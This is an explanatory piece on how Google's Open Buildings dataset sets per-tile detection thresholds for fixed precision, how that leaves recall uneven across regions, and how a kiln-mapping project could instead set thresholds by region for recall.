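Google's *Open Buildings* has 1.8 billion building detections in Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. The detector's accuracy varies from place to place. For each large map tile, Google therefore publishes the scores above which an estimated 80%, 85% or 90% of detections are real buildings, along with the number of samples behind each estimate.

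With a single threshold everywhere, a tile of bare rock could be full of false alarms while a tile of farmland had almost none. With the 90% thresholds, users can expect about one in ten detections to be false in either tile.

They don't make recall equal, and can make it less equal. Two invented tiles have 1,000 buildings each:

| | Score threshold for 90% precision | Detections kept | Real buildings among them | Recall |
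|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile where the detector works well | 0.70 | 850 | 765 | 0.77 |
| Tile where it works badly | 0.85 | 400 | 360 | 0.36 |

Detections in both tiles are 90% precise, but the first tile appears to have more than twice as many buildings. Someone using the map to share out vaccines or electricity connections would give too little to the second. Correcting the counts requires each tile's recall, which the published file of thresholds doesn't include.

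Users can't lower the threshold below 0.65 to find more buildings, because Google removed every detection that scored less than that. No threshold can recover buildings that were hidden by cloud or built after the satellite image was taken. The tiles average about 330,000 km², which is larger than Uttar Pradesh, so a threshold that gives 90% precision across a tile may give much lower precision in its deserts and higher precision in its towns.

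A kiln project could set thresholds by region in the same way, but choose them for recall. In each region, people would search randomly chosen land until they had found about 100 kilns, then pick the highest threshold that keeps, say, 85 of them. The number of false alarms people have to delete would then vary by region. If the detector gives no box to more than 15 of the 100 kilns, no threshold will reach the target, and that region needs more local training images.
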